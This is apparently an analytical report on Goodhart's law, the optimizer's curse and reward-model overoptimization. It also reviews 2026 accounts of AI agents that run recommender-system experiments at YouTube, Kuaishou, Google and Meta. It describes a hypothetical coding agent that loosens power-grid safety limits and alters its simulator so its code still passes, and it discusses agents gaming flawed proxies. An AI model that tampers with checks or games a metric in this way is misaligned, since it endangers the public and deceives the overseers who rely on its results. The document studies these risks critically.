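Let *V* be a variant's true value, meaning how much good it does users, and let its proxy score be *U* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is an error. Suppose *V* and *X* are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone tries *n* variants and keeps the one with the highest score.

The scores have variance 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the winner's score averages 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18. To find out how much of that is real, one can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give for this situation. When both variables have mean zero,

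E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*))

Here the fraction is one half, so with ten variants the winner's true value averages 1.09. With 100 variants, the winner's score averages 3.55 and its true value averages 1.77. A firm that goes from ten trials to 100 therefore gets a better product on average, but the score overstates the product's value by an average of 1.77 instead of 1.09.

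A noisier metric doesn't reverse this. If the error has nine times the variance of the true value, only a tenth of the winner's score reflects its true value, but that value still rises from 0.49 with ten variants to 0.79 with 100.

If the error is negatively correlated with the true value, selecting for higher scores can lower the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows the two to be correlated. If the true value has variance *a*, the error has variance *b*, and their covariance is *c*, the share of a high score that reflects true value is (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*). The paper covers the case where the true value varies more than the error, and there the share is always positive. Now suppose that *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5. The scores have the same spread as before, so the winners still score 2.18 and 3.55, but their true values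 are now −0.54 and −0.89. More trials do more damage because the metric was already negatively correlated with users' good.

In this normal model, extra trials either always help or always hurt, depending on that correlation, so they can't help at first and hurt later.

### The optimizer's curse in A/B tests

Management science calls the gap between a winner's score and its true value the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider a manager choosing among alternatives by their estimated value. Suppose three projects are each worth exactly zero, and the estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen project will fall short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. This happens even though the estimates are unbiased, because picking the highest favors projects whose errors happened to be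 positive. The shortfall is smaller when the projects really differ in value. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures in 2007, but this pattern held. The shortfall is therefore relatively large for mature products, whose variants are often nearly equal.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate toward the value expected beforehand. In the first example above, it halves every score. The forecast is then right on average, but the same variant still wins. The correction can change the winner only if some scores are more reliable than others.

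Lee and Shen's *Winner's Curse* (2018) analyzes the bias that arises in A/B testing when a firm adds up the measured effects of the features it launched. In the earlier example of a video site, the new ranking truly adds 0.3 minutes a day, and with 100,000 users in each group the standard error is 0.22 minutes. If the firm requires a measured gain at least about two standard errors above zero, this change launches only when its measured gain is at least 0.44 minutes, which overstates the true gain. With a million users in each group, the threshold falls to 0.14 minutes, the measured gain nearly always exceeds it, and the bias almost disappears. Amazon's *Overcoming the winner's curse* derives the general result that the bias shrinks as tests become more powerful. An agent that divided the same users among ten times as many separate tests would make each test less powerful and so increase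 the bias.

However, the optimizer's curse in A/B testing comes only from chance differences between the groups of users, not from the gap between the metric and what is good for them. A firm can remove the resulting bias by repeating the test on new users. If OpenAI had repeated its trial of HH, it would probably have found again that people liked the flattery. The curse therefore explains why a firm's launches add up to less than its tests estimated, but not GPT-4o's flattery or the anger in Facebook's feed.

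### Errors with heavy tails

Normal errors are hardly ever enormous, but real ones sometimes are. When Bing's revenue jumped, the usual explanation would have been a billing bug. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out what happens when huge errors are common enough. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.) Their theorem assumes the following:

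- The true value *V* and the error *X* are independent, and *V* has a finite mean.
- *X* is subexponential. This means that, for large *x*, the chance that two independent errors add up to more than *x* is about twice the chance that a single error exceeds *x*. A huge total almost always comes from one huge error.
- *V* has a sufficiently lighter tail than *X*. For some *p* > 1, the ratio *t*^*p* × P(*V* > *t*) / P(*X* > *t*) goes to zero as *t* grows.

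Then E[*V* | *V* + *X* ≥ *t*] approaches E[*V*] as *t* goes to infinity, so a variant that clears a very high threshold is, on average, about as good as one picked at random. The theorem is about a rising threshold, but the result also applies to the best of *n* trials as *n* grows, because the best of more trials has in effect cleared a higher threshold.

A variant can score 10 with a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If the true value and the error both follow a standard normal distribution, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second. If the true value is still normal but the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*² for *x* above 1, the second combination is more than 30,000 times as likely as the first. A score of 10 is then almost certainly a fluke or a bug.

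This makes strong selection useless but not harmful. As long as errors are independent of true value, a higher true value can only help a variant win, so the winner can't be worse on average than a randomly chosen variant. A random variant may still be worse than the product it replaces. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the useless case the weak version of Goodhart's law and the harmful case the strong version.

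Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case by giving the largest errors to the variants with the lowest true value. The average true value among variants that score above *m* is then roughly (*η*/*m*)^(*b*−1), where *η* is the smallest possible error and a larger *b* means the errors have a thinner tail. Doubling *m* cuts this average to a quarter when *b* = 3 and to an eighth when *b* = 4. The thinner tail does more harm in this example, so how errors relate to true value can matter more than how large they get.

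Whether errors in practice have heavy tails is an open question. Kwa and colleagues looked at reward models, which supply the score in much chatbot training and are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. One such model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers were approximately normally distributed, though its scores for random text were harder to classify. That is mildly reassuring about chatbot training but is little evidence about watch time or revenue. A firm could also cap its metric, since the theorem fails for bounded errors. But the agent would then have no incentive to seek very large real gains or avoid very large losses, which would be a serious fault in, for example, a stock-trading agent.

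### Variants that win because of a harmful feature

A simpler condition is that a few variants contain a feature that wins on the metric but harms users. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, from Microsoft, gives an example. If a search engine's results get worse, people have to search more, so its share of queries goes up in the short term, but later they give up on it.

If 2% of variants have such a feature, the chance of trying at least one in *n* independent trials is 1 − 0.98^*n*, which is 18% for ten trials and 87% for 100. To illustrate the effect on users, we can add these harmful variants to the first example, assuming that they always win and that each has a true value of −3 (an invented figure).

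| Variants tried | Winner's true value, no harmful variants | Chance of trying a harmful variant | Winner's true value, 2% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | −0.06 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 10% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 18% | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 87% | −2.37 |

Now selection helps at first and hurts later, and the best number of trials is five. If the harm were milder, the best number would be higher, but the chance of picking a harmful variant would still approach certainty as trials increased.

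Of the simple models, this one fits the firms' record best, since flattery and provocation both won because of the qualities that made them harmful. On this model, a guardrail that catches nine out of ten harmful variants lowers their share from 2% to 0.2%. The chance that at least one gets through in 100 trials is then 18%, the same as in ten trials with no guardrail. YouTube's agents have raised the number of experiments to about 100 a week, from roughly one to ten. A firm that runs ten times as many experiments has to cut the share of harmful variants it misses to a tenth to keep the same risk.

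### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured a rise and fall of this kind in 2022. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model instead of people as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its labels for pairs of answers. Then they optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

One of their methods was best-of-*n*, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured how far this moves the answers from the model's usual ones by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

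*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back to its starting point at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the best fit was *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), which also rises and then falls. They chose the best-of-*n* formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. Even so, 60,000 answers is not as extreme as it sounds, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*. It is 1.4 for ten answers, 3.6 for 100 and 10 for 60,000.

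Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise can't produce the fall, for the reason given above. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues think the error and the true value were correlated, which is compatible with that explanation. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the problem. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely moved the peak, which is weak evidence against the idea that a more capable proposer games a metric sooner.

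Later work has extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits training methods that use no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on *M*, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They proved that in a simple model with normally distributed rewards, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *K* is the permitted KL divergence. When they trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain for the smallest proxy model followed √log *M* closely, although log *M* fitted almost as well.

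They compare the process to picking among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons, which is nearly the example that opened this section. In practice, extra selection helps only as long as there is enough data behind the proxy, and adding data increases the gain only slowly. If every comparison is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit on the gain by less than 40%.

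These results apply only partly to A/B tests, because the proxy in the study is a frozen model, while each A/B test collects new data from real users. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the proxy on fresh labels should reduce the loss. The curves are therefore a better guide to offline screening in a system like YouTube's, where an agent evaluates candidates on stored data, than to its live trials. But new user data doesn't help if the metric measures the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, and that gap was the main problem in the firms' cases.

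In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the limiting case of optimization, in which an agent knows its environment perfectly and finds the best possible policy for a fixed proxy. They prove that keeping the average result above a safety threshold requires a proxy with at least *D*/*p* bits of information about what its designer wants. *D* measures how far the threshold lies above the result of optimizing an arbitrary goal, and *p* is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The basic proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another.

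How alarming this is depends on the numbers. If the best outcome is worth 1, the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, and *p* is one in a million, then *D* is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues could not hold that much information, but a big company could collect it. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be astronomically larger, because they define an outcome as an entire history of events. They may be right, but nobody has measured *p* or *D* for a real system. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a suitable proxy with very little information can still improve on doing nothing if the agent optimizes it gently enough.

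### When an agent chooses the variants

An agent uses past results to propose new variants, whereas the simple models treat variants as random draws from a fixed supply. At YouTube, Wang and colleagues give the agent a journal of past configurations and their results, with the best offline scores at the top, and ask it both to exploit what has worked and to explore. If a harmful feature wins once, later proposals are likely to include more of it, and the 2% will rise. Errors can also build up when each winner becomes the baseline for the next trial.

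In the equations, *X* is the metric's error, which nobody can see in advance. But a language model may be able to predict which variants are harmful. If it uses those predictions to avoid harmful variants, and only one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, the chance of trying at least one in 100 trials is about 10%. If it instead looks for harmful variants, and one proposal in five is harmful, the chance is 89% after only ten trials. So to judge how dangerous the merger is, we need evidence about what agents choose to propose as well as the number of trials.

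The simple models also leave out the possibility that an agent interferes with the measurement. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for keeping outages low and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of manipulating a proxy, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that were. Repeating a test counters the optimizer's curse, but it would not help with the power grid, because the altered simulator would pass the code every time.

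## Deployed agents that run experiments on recommender systems

In 2026, several large firms published accounts of agents that run experiments on their recommender systems. All of these cases are partial mergers, in which the agent changes a ranking model, though a few of the agents also revise their own instructions. They nearly repeat the Facebook and OpenAI cases with an agent in place of the engineers, so it matters which of the engineers' decisions the agent now makes.

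### YouTube's agents and the reward they rewrite

The upper level of Wang and colleagues' two-level formula is the choice of a configuration Φ, including the reward, that does well on the north-star metric M. At YouTube, two agents built on Google's Gemini models now do most of the work of choosing Φ.

The offline agent begins a new run each day and wakes every five minutes, when it may propose changes to the model, start training jobs, query user logs or score candidates. It works on stored data, so users don't see its experiments. The online agent runs once a day. It ranks the candidates, trains the best few, gives them a share of live traffic, collects the results and shuts down the tests of candidates that have dropped out of the top group. Both agents consult the shared journal of past experiments, which includes live results for any configuration that reached users. The offline agent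 can therefore identify kinds of change that look good on stored data but repeatedly fail in live tests.

The agent does much better with the journal. Wang and colleagues had the agent improve the training algorithm with and without the journal, in six runs of 70 ideas each. On a standardized scale where lower is better, the loss averaged −0.84 with the full journal and 1.05 with none. So the agent adapts its proposals to results, as a human experimenter would.

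People still define success through the agents' prompts, which list the online metrics in order of importance and set guardrails, such as a limit on how far a particular metric may rise. Engineers also give the offline agent an initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. Wang and colleagues say that the method requires nothing else from engineers.

In its three roles, the offline agent changes the training algorithm, the architecture, and the reward. It can compare candidate algorithms and architectures by their loss, but not candidate rewards, because a model that only has to predict clicks has an easier task, and so a lower loss, than one that also has to predict satisfaction. For rewards, the agent instead searches the logs for signals that accompany desirable behavior. It might find, for instance, that people watch shared videos for longer. It then writes a new reward, trains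 a model on it, and checks the model against a separate measure, such as how well its predictions match the videos people watched for a long time.

This puts another proxy between the reward and M. Facebook's staff decided by hand that a serious comment was worth 30 points, whereas YouTube's agent chooses a reward partly because it helps predict engagement. The live test then measures M. If compulsive viewing raises both long watches and M, the reward will pass both checks.

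The agent's main discovery in this role was a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. The agent multiplied the old reward by this signal. The table gives the live effects of this and other changes on the page where people watch videos, with 95% intervals.

| Change | Metric for all of YouTube | Metric for the watch page |
|---|---|---|
| New training algorithm | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
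| Gated architecture | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refinement of the gate | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Retuned reward | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

These gains are small, but the product is mature. Compared with the launches that engineers had made by hand in the previous six months, the agents' improvements on average beat 64% on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the page's own metric. On a second part of YouTube, a new architecture raised the local metric by 1.10%. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, and the hours that engineers spend on each experiment fell to zero.

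The refined gate raised the watch page's metric but had no detectable effect on YouTube as a whole, so the extra activity may have moved from elsewhere on the site.

The retuned reward raises a different problem because the agent relied on live tests alone, with no offline score. It adjusted four numbers and in two weeks found a setting that raised both metrics, which engineers had failed to do over several months. But an ordinary 95% interval does not account for how many settings the agent tried first. Out of 100 worthless changes, two or three would show a significant gain by chance. Repeating the test on new users would settle whether this gain is real.

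It wouldn't show whether users are better off. Wang and colleagues describe long-term user satisfaction as the true objective, but they identify the metrics that make up M only as "north star business metrics." The signals available for the reward include survey responses as well as watch time and retention, which is a good sign. Still, an outsider can't tell whether the new reward produced more enjoyment or just more use.

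There is also a little evidence that agents propose small changes by default. YouTube's agent would suggest a learning rate of 0.1 and then one of 0.11, until engineers told it to balance exploration, exploitation and innovation. Smaller changes are probably harmful less often, but firms have a reason to push their agents toward larger ones, since Wang and colleagues found that the biggest gains came from structural changes and new rewards.

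### AgentX at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, reported that three copies of its agent, AgentX, produced 374 ideas over three weeks for its app's main feed and "life service" business. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 became working code and went into live tests, and 10 did well enough to qualify for full rollout.

Eight of the ten were for the main feed, and *AgentX* reports that together they increased the time users spend in the app by 0.561%. If Kuaishou got this figure by adding the separate test results, it is probably somewhat too high, because the effects measured in winning tests tend to be overestimates. The other two brought in more than 100 million yuan in annualized revenue.

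One agent generates ideas from past experiments, system documentation, data analysis and research papers. After automated checks, a person approves, revises, defers or rejects each idea on the shortlist. A second agent writes the code, and a third assigns traffic, reads the results and gives a verdict of keep, extend or discard.

About 5.1% of ideas from Kuaishou's engineers reach rollout, compared with 2.7% of AgentX's. AgentX makes up for its lower success rate by running more tests. Each copy runs 12 at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer, and produces 3.7 times as much added app time per week. If a fixed share of ideas is harmful, a firm that needs twice as many ideas per success also exposes its users to more harmful ideas per success, unless its reviewers catch them.

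Of the 268 ideas the reviewers rejected, 64.7% needed a parameter that another experiment was already using, and 14.5% needed data about users or videos that the system didn't have. Only 1.2%, or about three ideas, were rejected for a weak hypothesis, a risk to a guardrail or a likely null result.

The 1.2% is a minimum. Kuaishou put each idea in a single category, following a fixed order that began with parameter conflicts, so an idea that conflicted with another experiment and also threatened a guardrail counted only as a conflict. The figure also leaves out the 90 ideas that reached users and then failed. It is therefore weak evidence that AgentX rarely proposes anything risky, or that nobody was looking for risky ideas.

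#### Guardrails that can give way

At Kuaishou, only a severe guardrail breach blocks a change outright. A moderate breach sends the change to exception review, where it can still go ahead if its benefit is large enough.

Part of the reason is statistical. If a firm tracks 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change will set off at least one of them 64% of the time. A firm that treated every alarm as final would therefore reject most of its good changes. Kuaishou also gives each line of business its own guardrails and combines several objectives into one "lifetime-value" score, so that a drop in one metric doesn't have to block a change.

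The other part is a decision about values. *AgentX* says a change may proceed if its gain justifies the "externality," meaning damage to something other than the change's target. At Facebook, Zuckerberg would not accept a repair that lowered the main metric too much. Kuaishou's rule covers the reverse case, allowing moderate damage elsewhere in exchange for a large gain in the main metric. This may often be sensible, since nearly every change to a large product makes something slightly worse. But a bigger gain can excuse more damage, and flattery and provocation both produced big gains. Kuaishou hasn't published the number of rollouts that went through exception review, which would be very informative.

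#### A signal that can reward bait

One of AgentX's experiments is unusually close to the Facebook case. The goal was to raise watch time in the main feed. The agent proposed a bonus for "post-consumption value," or *P*, a score based on whether people share, save or replay a video after watching it. The first version multiplied a video's base score *B* as follows:

score = *B* × (1 + *βP*)

Here *β* sets the size of the bonus. In the live test, watch time rose by 0.021%, too little to be reliable. The number of active devices fell by 0.023%, and some measures of variety fell slightly. The evaluating agent concluded, without a person pointing it out, that the formula boosted every video with a high *P*, including low-quality bait that people share. Facebook took far longer to act on a similar problem with reshares.

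The second version used a base score geared to watch time, varied *β* with how active the user was, and replaced *P* with

*G*(*P*) = max(*P* − *τ*, 0)

so that a video gets no bonus until *P* exceeds a threshold *τ*. Watch time then rose by 0.071%, and the guardrails for user experience held steady.

*AgentX* calls the threshold a quality gate, but the threshold doesn't separate good videos from bait. It removes videos with a low *P*, and bait was a worry because its *P* is high. If *τ* is 0.2, a good video has a *P* of 0.3, and a piece of bait has a *P* of 0.6, then the bait's bonus is twice the good video's under the first formula. Under the second, the bonuses are in proportion to 0.4 and 0.1, so the bait's is four times as large. The metric may have gone up because of the other two changes, or simply because the new formula is better at raising watch time. The agent correctly identified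 a flaw in its proxy but then accepted a fix because the metric went up, much as a busy engineer might have.

### Google Discover and Kuaishou's shop

*AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that tune Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos. The agents adjust settings rather than rewrite models. These settings include the weights that combine several models' predictions into one score, as Facebook's points did. One agent proposes settings, and a second criticizes them and drops the weaker ones. Another writes the configuration, schedules the A/B test and collects the results. Engineers can inspect a file for each task that lists the north-star metrics and their priority.

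Wu and colleagues write that the system no longer needs human effort, but they require its operators to review each test before it starts. That review is the main difference from YouTube's system, where the online agent decides which candidates go live.

The results suggest that such agents will work toward whatever metric they are given. In two tasks, the agents raised two engagement metrics by between 0.19% and 0.90%. In a third, where the goal was a more varied feed, they raised a diversity metric by 3.43%, and engagement also rose slightly. A firm could presumably give the agents a measure of users' well-being instead, but the difficulty is in having a good measure and wanting to use it.

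People have a smaller part in the system that Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, built for shopping on Kuaishou. Before a strategy goes live, human experts may stop it if it endangers the system, but they don't modify it or judge whether it is beneficial. The agent then reads the results and designs the next round. It rates each strategy by a formula which, in simplified form, is

*U* = (weighted gains in core metrics) − *λ* × (weighted losses in guardrail metrics)

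where *λ* sets how heavily losses count. The agent's second strategy raised sales by 2.57%, while its estimates for all four guardrails were slightly negative, with losses adding up to 1.37 points. With every weight and *λ* set to 1, and ignoring the discount that the agent applies to noisy results, *U* is still 1.20. As in exception review, a large enough gain can outweigh the losses, although here it happens inside a formula. The agent also treats guardrails as hard limits when it screens strategies before launch, but at that stage it can only predict the losses.

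The agent had raised sales by 4.83% (interval 2.38% to 7.27%) after trying five strategies in eight days. Human experts took 14 days and raised them by 2.68% (interval −0.22% to 5.58%). Jiang and colleagues conclude that the agent did better. It was faster, but if these are 95% intervals from independent tests, the difference of 2.15 points has a margin of error of about 3.8 points, so the agent's strategy may be no better than the experts'.

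Jiang and colleagues also report gains on all four guardrails for the final strategy, but every interval includes zero, so it would be more accurate to say that the test detected no harm. The guardrails were watch time, sales through live streams, and sales and orders across the platform. They protect Kuaishou's other lines of business from the change, but none would detect that a shopper bought something on impulse and regretted it.

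### Systems that stop before the live test

Meta has published accounts of three systems in which agents do the offline research and people take over before users are involved. The first, the Ranking Engineer Agent, works on the models that rank ads. Over days or weeks, it forms hypotheses, trains models, recovers from failures and plans the next round. An engineer approves the plan and the computing budget beforehand, and people give the final approval. Meta reports that the agent doubled average accuracy over baseline approaches on six models. It also reports that three engineers could cover eight models, where each model had previously needed two engineers. Meta does not define accuracy or give results from live tests, so the accuracy claim is hard to interpret.

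Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, put a human checkpoint after every stage. An engineer can replace the agent's hypothesis, change its plan, question its statistics or rewrite its proposal. The best result was a 2.56% reduction in offline error on an experimental model. The agent repeatedly promoted candidates after a single lucky training run, which is an example of the optimizer's curse. An automatic rule for repeating noisy runs made this much less common.

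They also kept the loop fixed and swapped the language model inside it. This kind of experiment could show whether metric gaming depends on the proposer. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 explored most aggressively under a basic prompt, while the Claude Sonnet models were more cautious. Under a stressful, competitive prompt, Sonnet 4.0 found the largest improvement of all and GPT-5 became more conservative. So both the proposer and the pressure a firm puts on it matter. But the study measured accuracy gains, not harm, so it can't show which models would game a metric.

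Meta's newest system works on the search suggestions that appear when someone taps an empty search bar. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) reports that the system tested 1,097 candidate changes offline over 31 days and kept 325. People reviewed the combined model and ran the A/B test, in which the number of searches rose by 0.23% (±0.15 percentage points). This estimate is more trustworthy than its size suggests, because people tested one finished model live instead of picking the best of many live results.

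An earlier version of the system is the clearest example of an agent optimizing a flawed proxy. Its objective was a measure of how well the model predicted clicks, which gave too much credit for trivially predictable results, where a person was going straight to a known destination. The agent kept finding improvements on this measure, but they did not reliably carry over to live use. Engineers diagnosed the problem and changed the objective, giving 70% of the weight to what people did after clicking. No one has reported harm to users, and there was no sign that the agent was trying to cheat. The case supports the claim that selecting for a proxy produces gaming whoever runs the selection, and it shows why firms benefit from keeping a person in charge of the metric.

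The new metric may also have a weakness. Microsoft's researchers warned that people search more when results get worse, so a rise in searches could mean either that Meta's suggestions had become more useful or that people needed more attempts to find what they wanted. Measures of later engagement improved, which favors the first explanation, but the test lasted little more than a week. The new model also made the page appear more slowly, which breached a guardrail, but people launched it anyway. Li and colleagues note that an agent whose only objective is quality doesn't bring up such trade-offs on its own.

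Kuaishou has taken a similar approach in a successor to the part of AgentX that researches models. In the system described in *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), agents choose their own next experiment but can't redefine what the model has to predict, and people control deployment. Of 636 completed experiments, 560, or 88%, beat the existing model on an offline measure of ranking. AgentX's success rate in live tests was about 10%. The two systems tested different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that improving an offline measure is much easier than improving results with users. Some models that ranked better offline also made biased predictions, which the agents had to diagnose and repair. Gains in the five latest live tests included 0.3% to 0.8% in watch time and 15% to 20% in one segment's advertising spending.

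Other firms divide the work between agents and people in a similar way. The agents in *AutoLR* work alone until a candidate is ready, and then engineers decide whether it enters an A/B test. In the video-retrieval system of *Verify, Don't Trust* (2026), people control the research direction, approvals, the meaning of metrics, exceptions and when to stop.

### What the firms would have noticed

None of these firms reports that its agents harmed users, but this is weak evidence that they didn't. Most of the authors work for the companies whose systems they describe, and a firm has little reason to publish a deployment that went badly. Some of the numbers are also uncertain. *RecSys Factory* (2026), which describes agents in three lines of business, takes its live results from the business teams without reanalyzing them. It gives ranges across groups of users but no confidence intervals within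 each group.

The bigger problem is what the firms chose to measure. They mostly define success as time spent, clicks, searches, sales or advertising revenue, and their guardrails mostly concern speed or other parts of the business. *MLE Agents* acknowledges in its checklist that it does not concretely discuss misspecified rewards or effects that differ between groups of users. Facebook's 2018 change also looked fairly successful by measures like these, but surveys of users and studies of what was spreading showed problems. Comparable surveys of YouTube or Kuaishou users before and after the agents took over would be more useful evidence than another significant gain in engagement.

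Users are also less likely to complain. People could see the flattery in GPT-4o's answers, and they complained within days. Someone whose video feed has become slightly more compulsive has no other feed to compare it with. Each of a hundred small changes could go unnoticed, and so could their combined effect, unless the firm kept a group of users on the old system for a long time.

The accounts give even less evidence about the agents' goals. YouTube prompts its agent to maximize a list of metrics, and the other firms give their agents similar objectives, so an agent that maximizes them may just be following instructions. None of the firms reports showing an agent evidence that a winning change hurt users. The closest case is AgentX, where the agent treated bait as a problem, but it had a commercial reason to do so because the first formula hadn't raised watch time enough.

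### Who does each step

The harm at Facebook and OpenAI came from choosing what to count and then deciding to keep a variant that did well on it. People set the metrics in nearly all of the new systems, and in most they still have a say in what launches. For those systems, the old cases are about as good a precedent as they would be for the same firms without agents, because the same kinds of people can make the same mistakes, only with more variants to choose from. But the firms have given up the engineer who works on a single variant for weeks and may come to feel that something is wrong with it. OpenAI's testers had that feeling about GPT-4o, and the company overruled them. YouTube's engineers now spend no time on individual experiments, so there may be nobody there to notice a problem in this way.

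The systems differ most in who lets a variant reach users.

| System | Sets the metric | Proposes variants | Lets a variant into a live test | Runs the live test | Decides what to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | People | Agent, from a person's initial idea | Agent | Agent | People review the results |
| AgentX | People | Agent | People approve the idea before coding | Agent | Agent, with human review of some guardrail breaches |
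| AgenticRecTune | People | Agent | People | Agent | Not stated |
| A/B Agent | People | Agent | People, but only to stop risks to the system | Agent | Agent, between rounds |
| Ranking Engineer Agent | Not stated | Agent, with an engineer | People | No live test reported | People |
| A-MLE | People | Agent, with human approval | People | No live test reported | People |
| MLE Agents | People | Agent, with hints from engineers | People | People | People |
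| AutoLR | People | Agent | People | People | People |

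## Deployed agents that learn from their own trials and revise themselves

YouTube's agent keeps a journal of past experiments, so its trials already influence its later proposals. Some deployed systems go further and may change the agent's strategy, its instructions or the code it builds on after each trial, which brings them close to a full merger.

### A three-day cycle at Meta

Azhar, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, describe an agent that adjusts a live video recommender at Meta every three days. The recommender gathers candidate videos from several sources. Each source has a share of a fixed budget, which determines how many videos it can put forward. Engineers usually set such shares by hand and seldom revise them. A language model now does the work, in a cycle that always runs in the same order:

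1. Software collects figures on each source, such as how many videos it supplies and how often they turn into engaged views.
2. The agent recalls the last three cycles, including its own written assessments, the settings it chose and what followed.
3. It estimates the effect of its last change.
4. It proposes a larger or smaller share for each source, with a reason and a level of confidence.
5. If the proposal would exceed the budget, an ordinary optimization program finds the closest setting that fits.
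6. The new setting goes live and stays in place until the next cycle.

The agent looks for the setting *s* that maximizes engagement *J*ₜ(*s*) while keeping the cost *c*ₜ(*s*) within a budget *B*. The subscript *t* marks time, and the best setting changes as videos and viewing habits change. The agent therefore never finishes searching, and a safety review of its launch-day settings would soon be out of date.

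The agent made its first proposal before it had seen any trial results, and watch time rose slightly, with no significant change in the number of viewing sessions. In the second round it shifted the budget more aggressively and overcorrected, and the A/B test found no significant effect. It then refined the budget shares over several more cycles. In the final test, on millions of users, sessions rose by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15%, at no extra serving cost.

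The model's strategy changed between rounds without retraining, because its prompt now contained the results of its earlier choices. Kenton and colleagues test for this ability to adapt, and here the agent has it without an engineer's help.

Azhar and colleagues also conclude that the agent's decisions improve as the loop continues, but three rounds are weak evidence for that. A program that made random adjustments and kept the best would also tend to finish with its best result. YouTube's comparison of its agent with and without the journal was a better test of learning.

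The agent's ability to learn is also limited. When Meta has no A/B test of a change, the agent compares the periods before and after it. If each period lasts three days, one may include a weekend while the other doesn't. The agent's memory covers only nine days, but Facebook needed a year to find out that extra notifications lowered engagement. The agent could detect a fall in engagement months later but would have no record of the choice that caused it.

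The prompt instructs the agent to choose only from a fixed set of adjustments. It can't redefine engagement or edit the software that counts it, which rules out the most worrying kinds of gaming. But if one source mostly supplied videos that people watch compulsively and regret, those videos would generate views very efficiently, and the agent would give that source a larger share, as its instructions require.

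For now, a person monitors the agent's decisions and their effects. Azhar and colleagues expect automated guardrails to replace this supervision gradually as confidence in the agent grows. They list feasibility checks, limits on the size of a change, and safety constraints, which they don't specify. A limit on each change wouldn't prevent a slow drift. If each cycle raised a source's share by 10%, the share could double in 24 days. If no person is monitoring the agent, the guardrails would need to include some measure of whether users are better off.

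On a second Meta service, the agent decides how much computing to spend on different groups of users. Its first round saved millions of dollars a year. It then extended the change to more groups and increased the savings by 44%, with no statistically significant change in engagement. A careful engineer might well have done the same, but the agent treated the lack of detectable harm as sufficient reason to continue, and each extension could cause a loss too small for one test to detect.

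### What the agents remember

Jiang and colleagues built a shopping system in which the model, prompts and tuning rules stay fixed and only the store of past experiments grows. The agent's second strategy caused guardrail losses, which had mostly disappeared by the third, and by the fourth all four estimates were positive. The agent seems to have learned to respect its guardrails, but the estimates are so uncertain that it may have been reacting to noise.

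Having some stored experiments seems to matter much more than having many. When Jiang and colleagues removed the store of experiments, another language model's rating of the agent's proposals fell from 8.13 to 6.39. As the store grew from about 70 entries to about 576, the rating rose only from 8.33 to 8.42, though the tasks also changed over that period.

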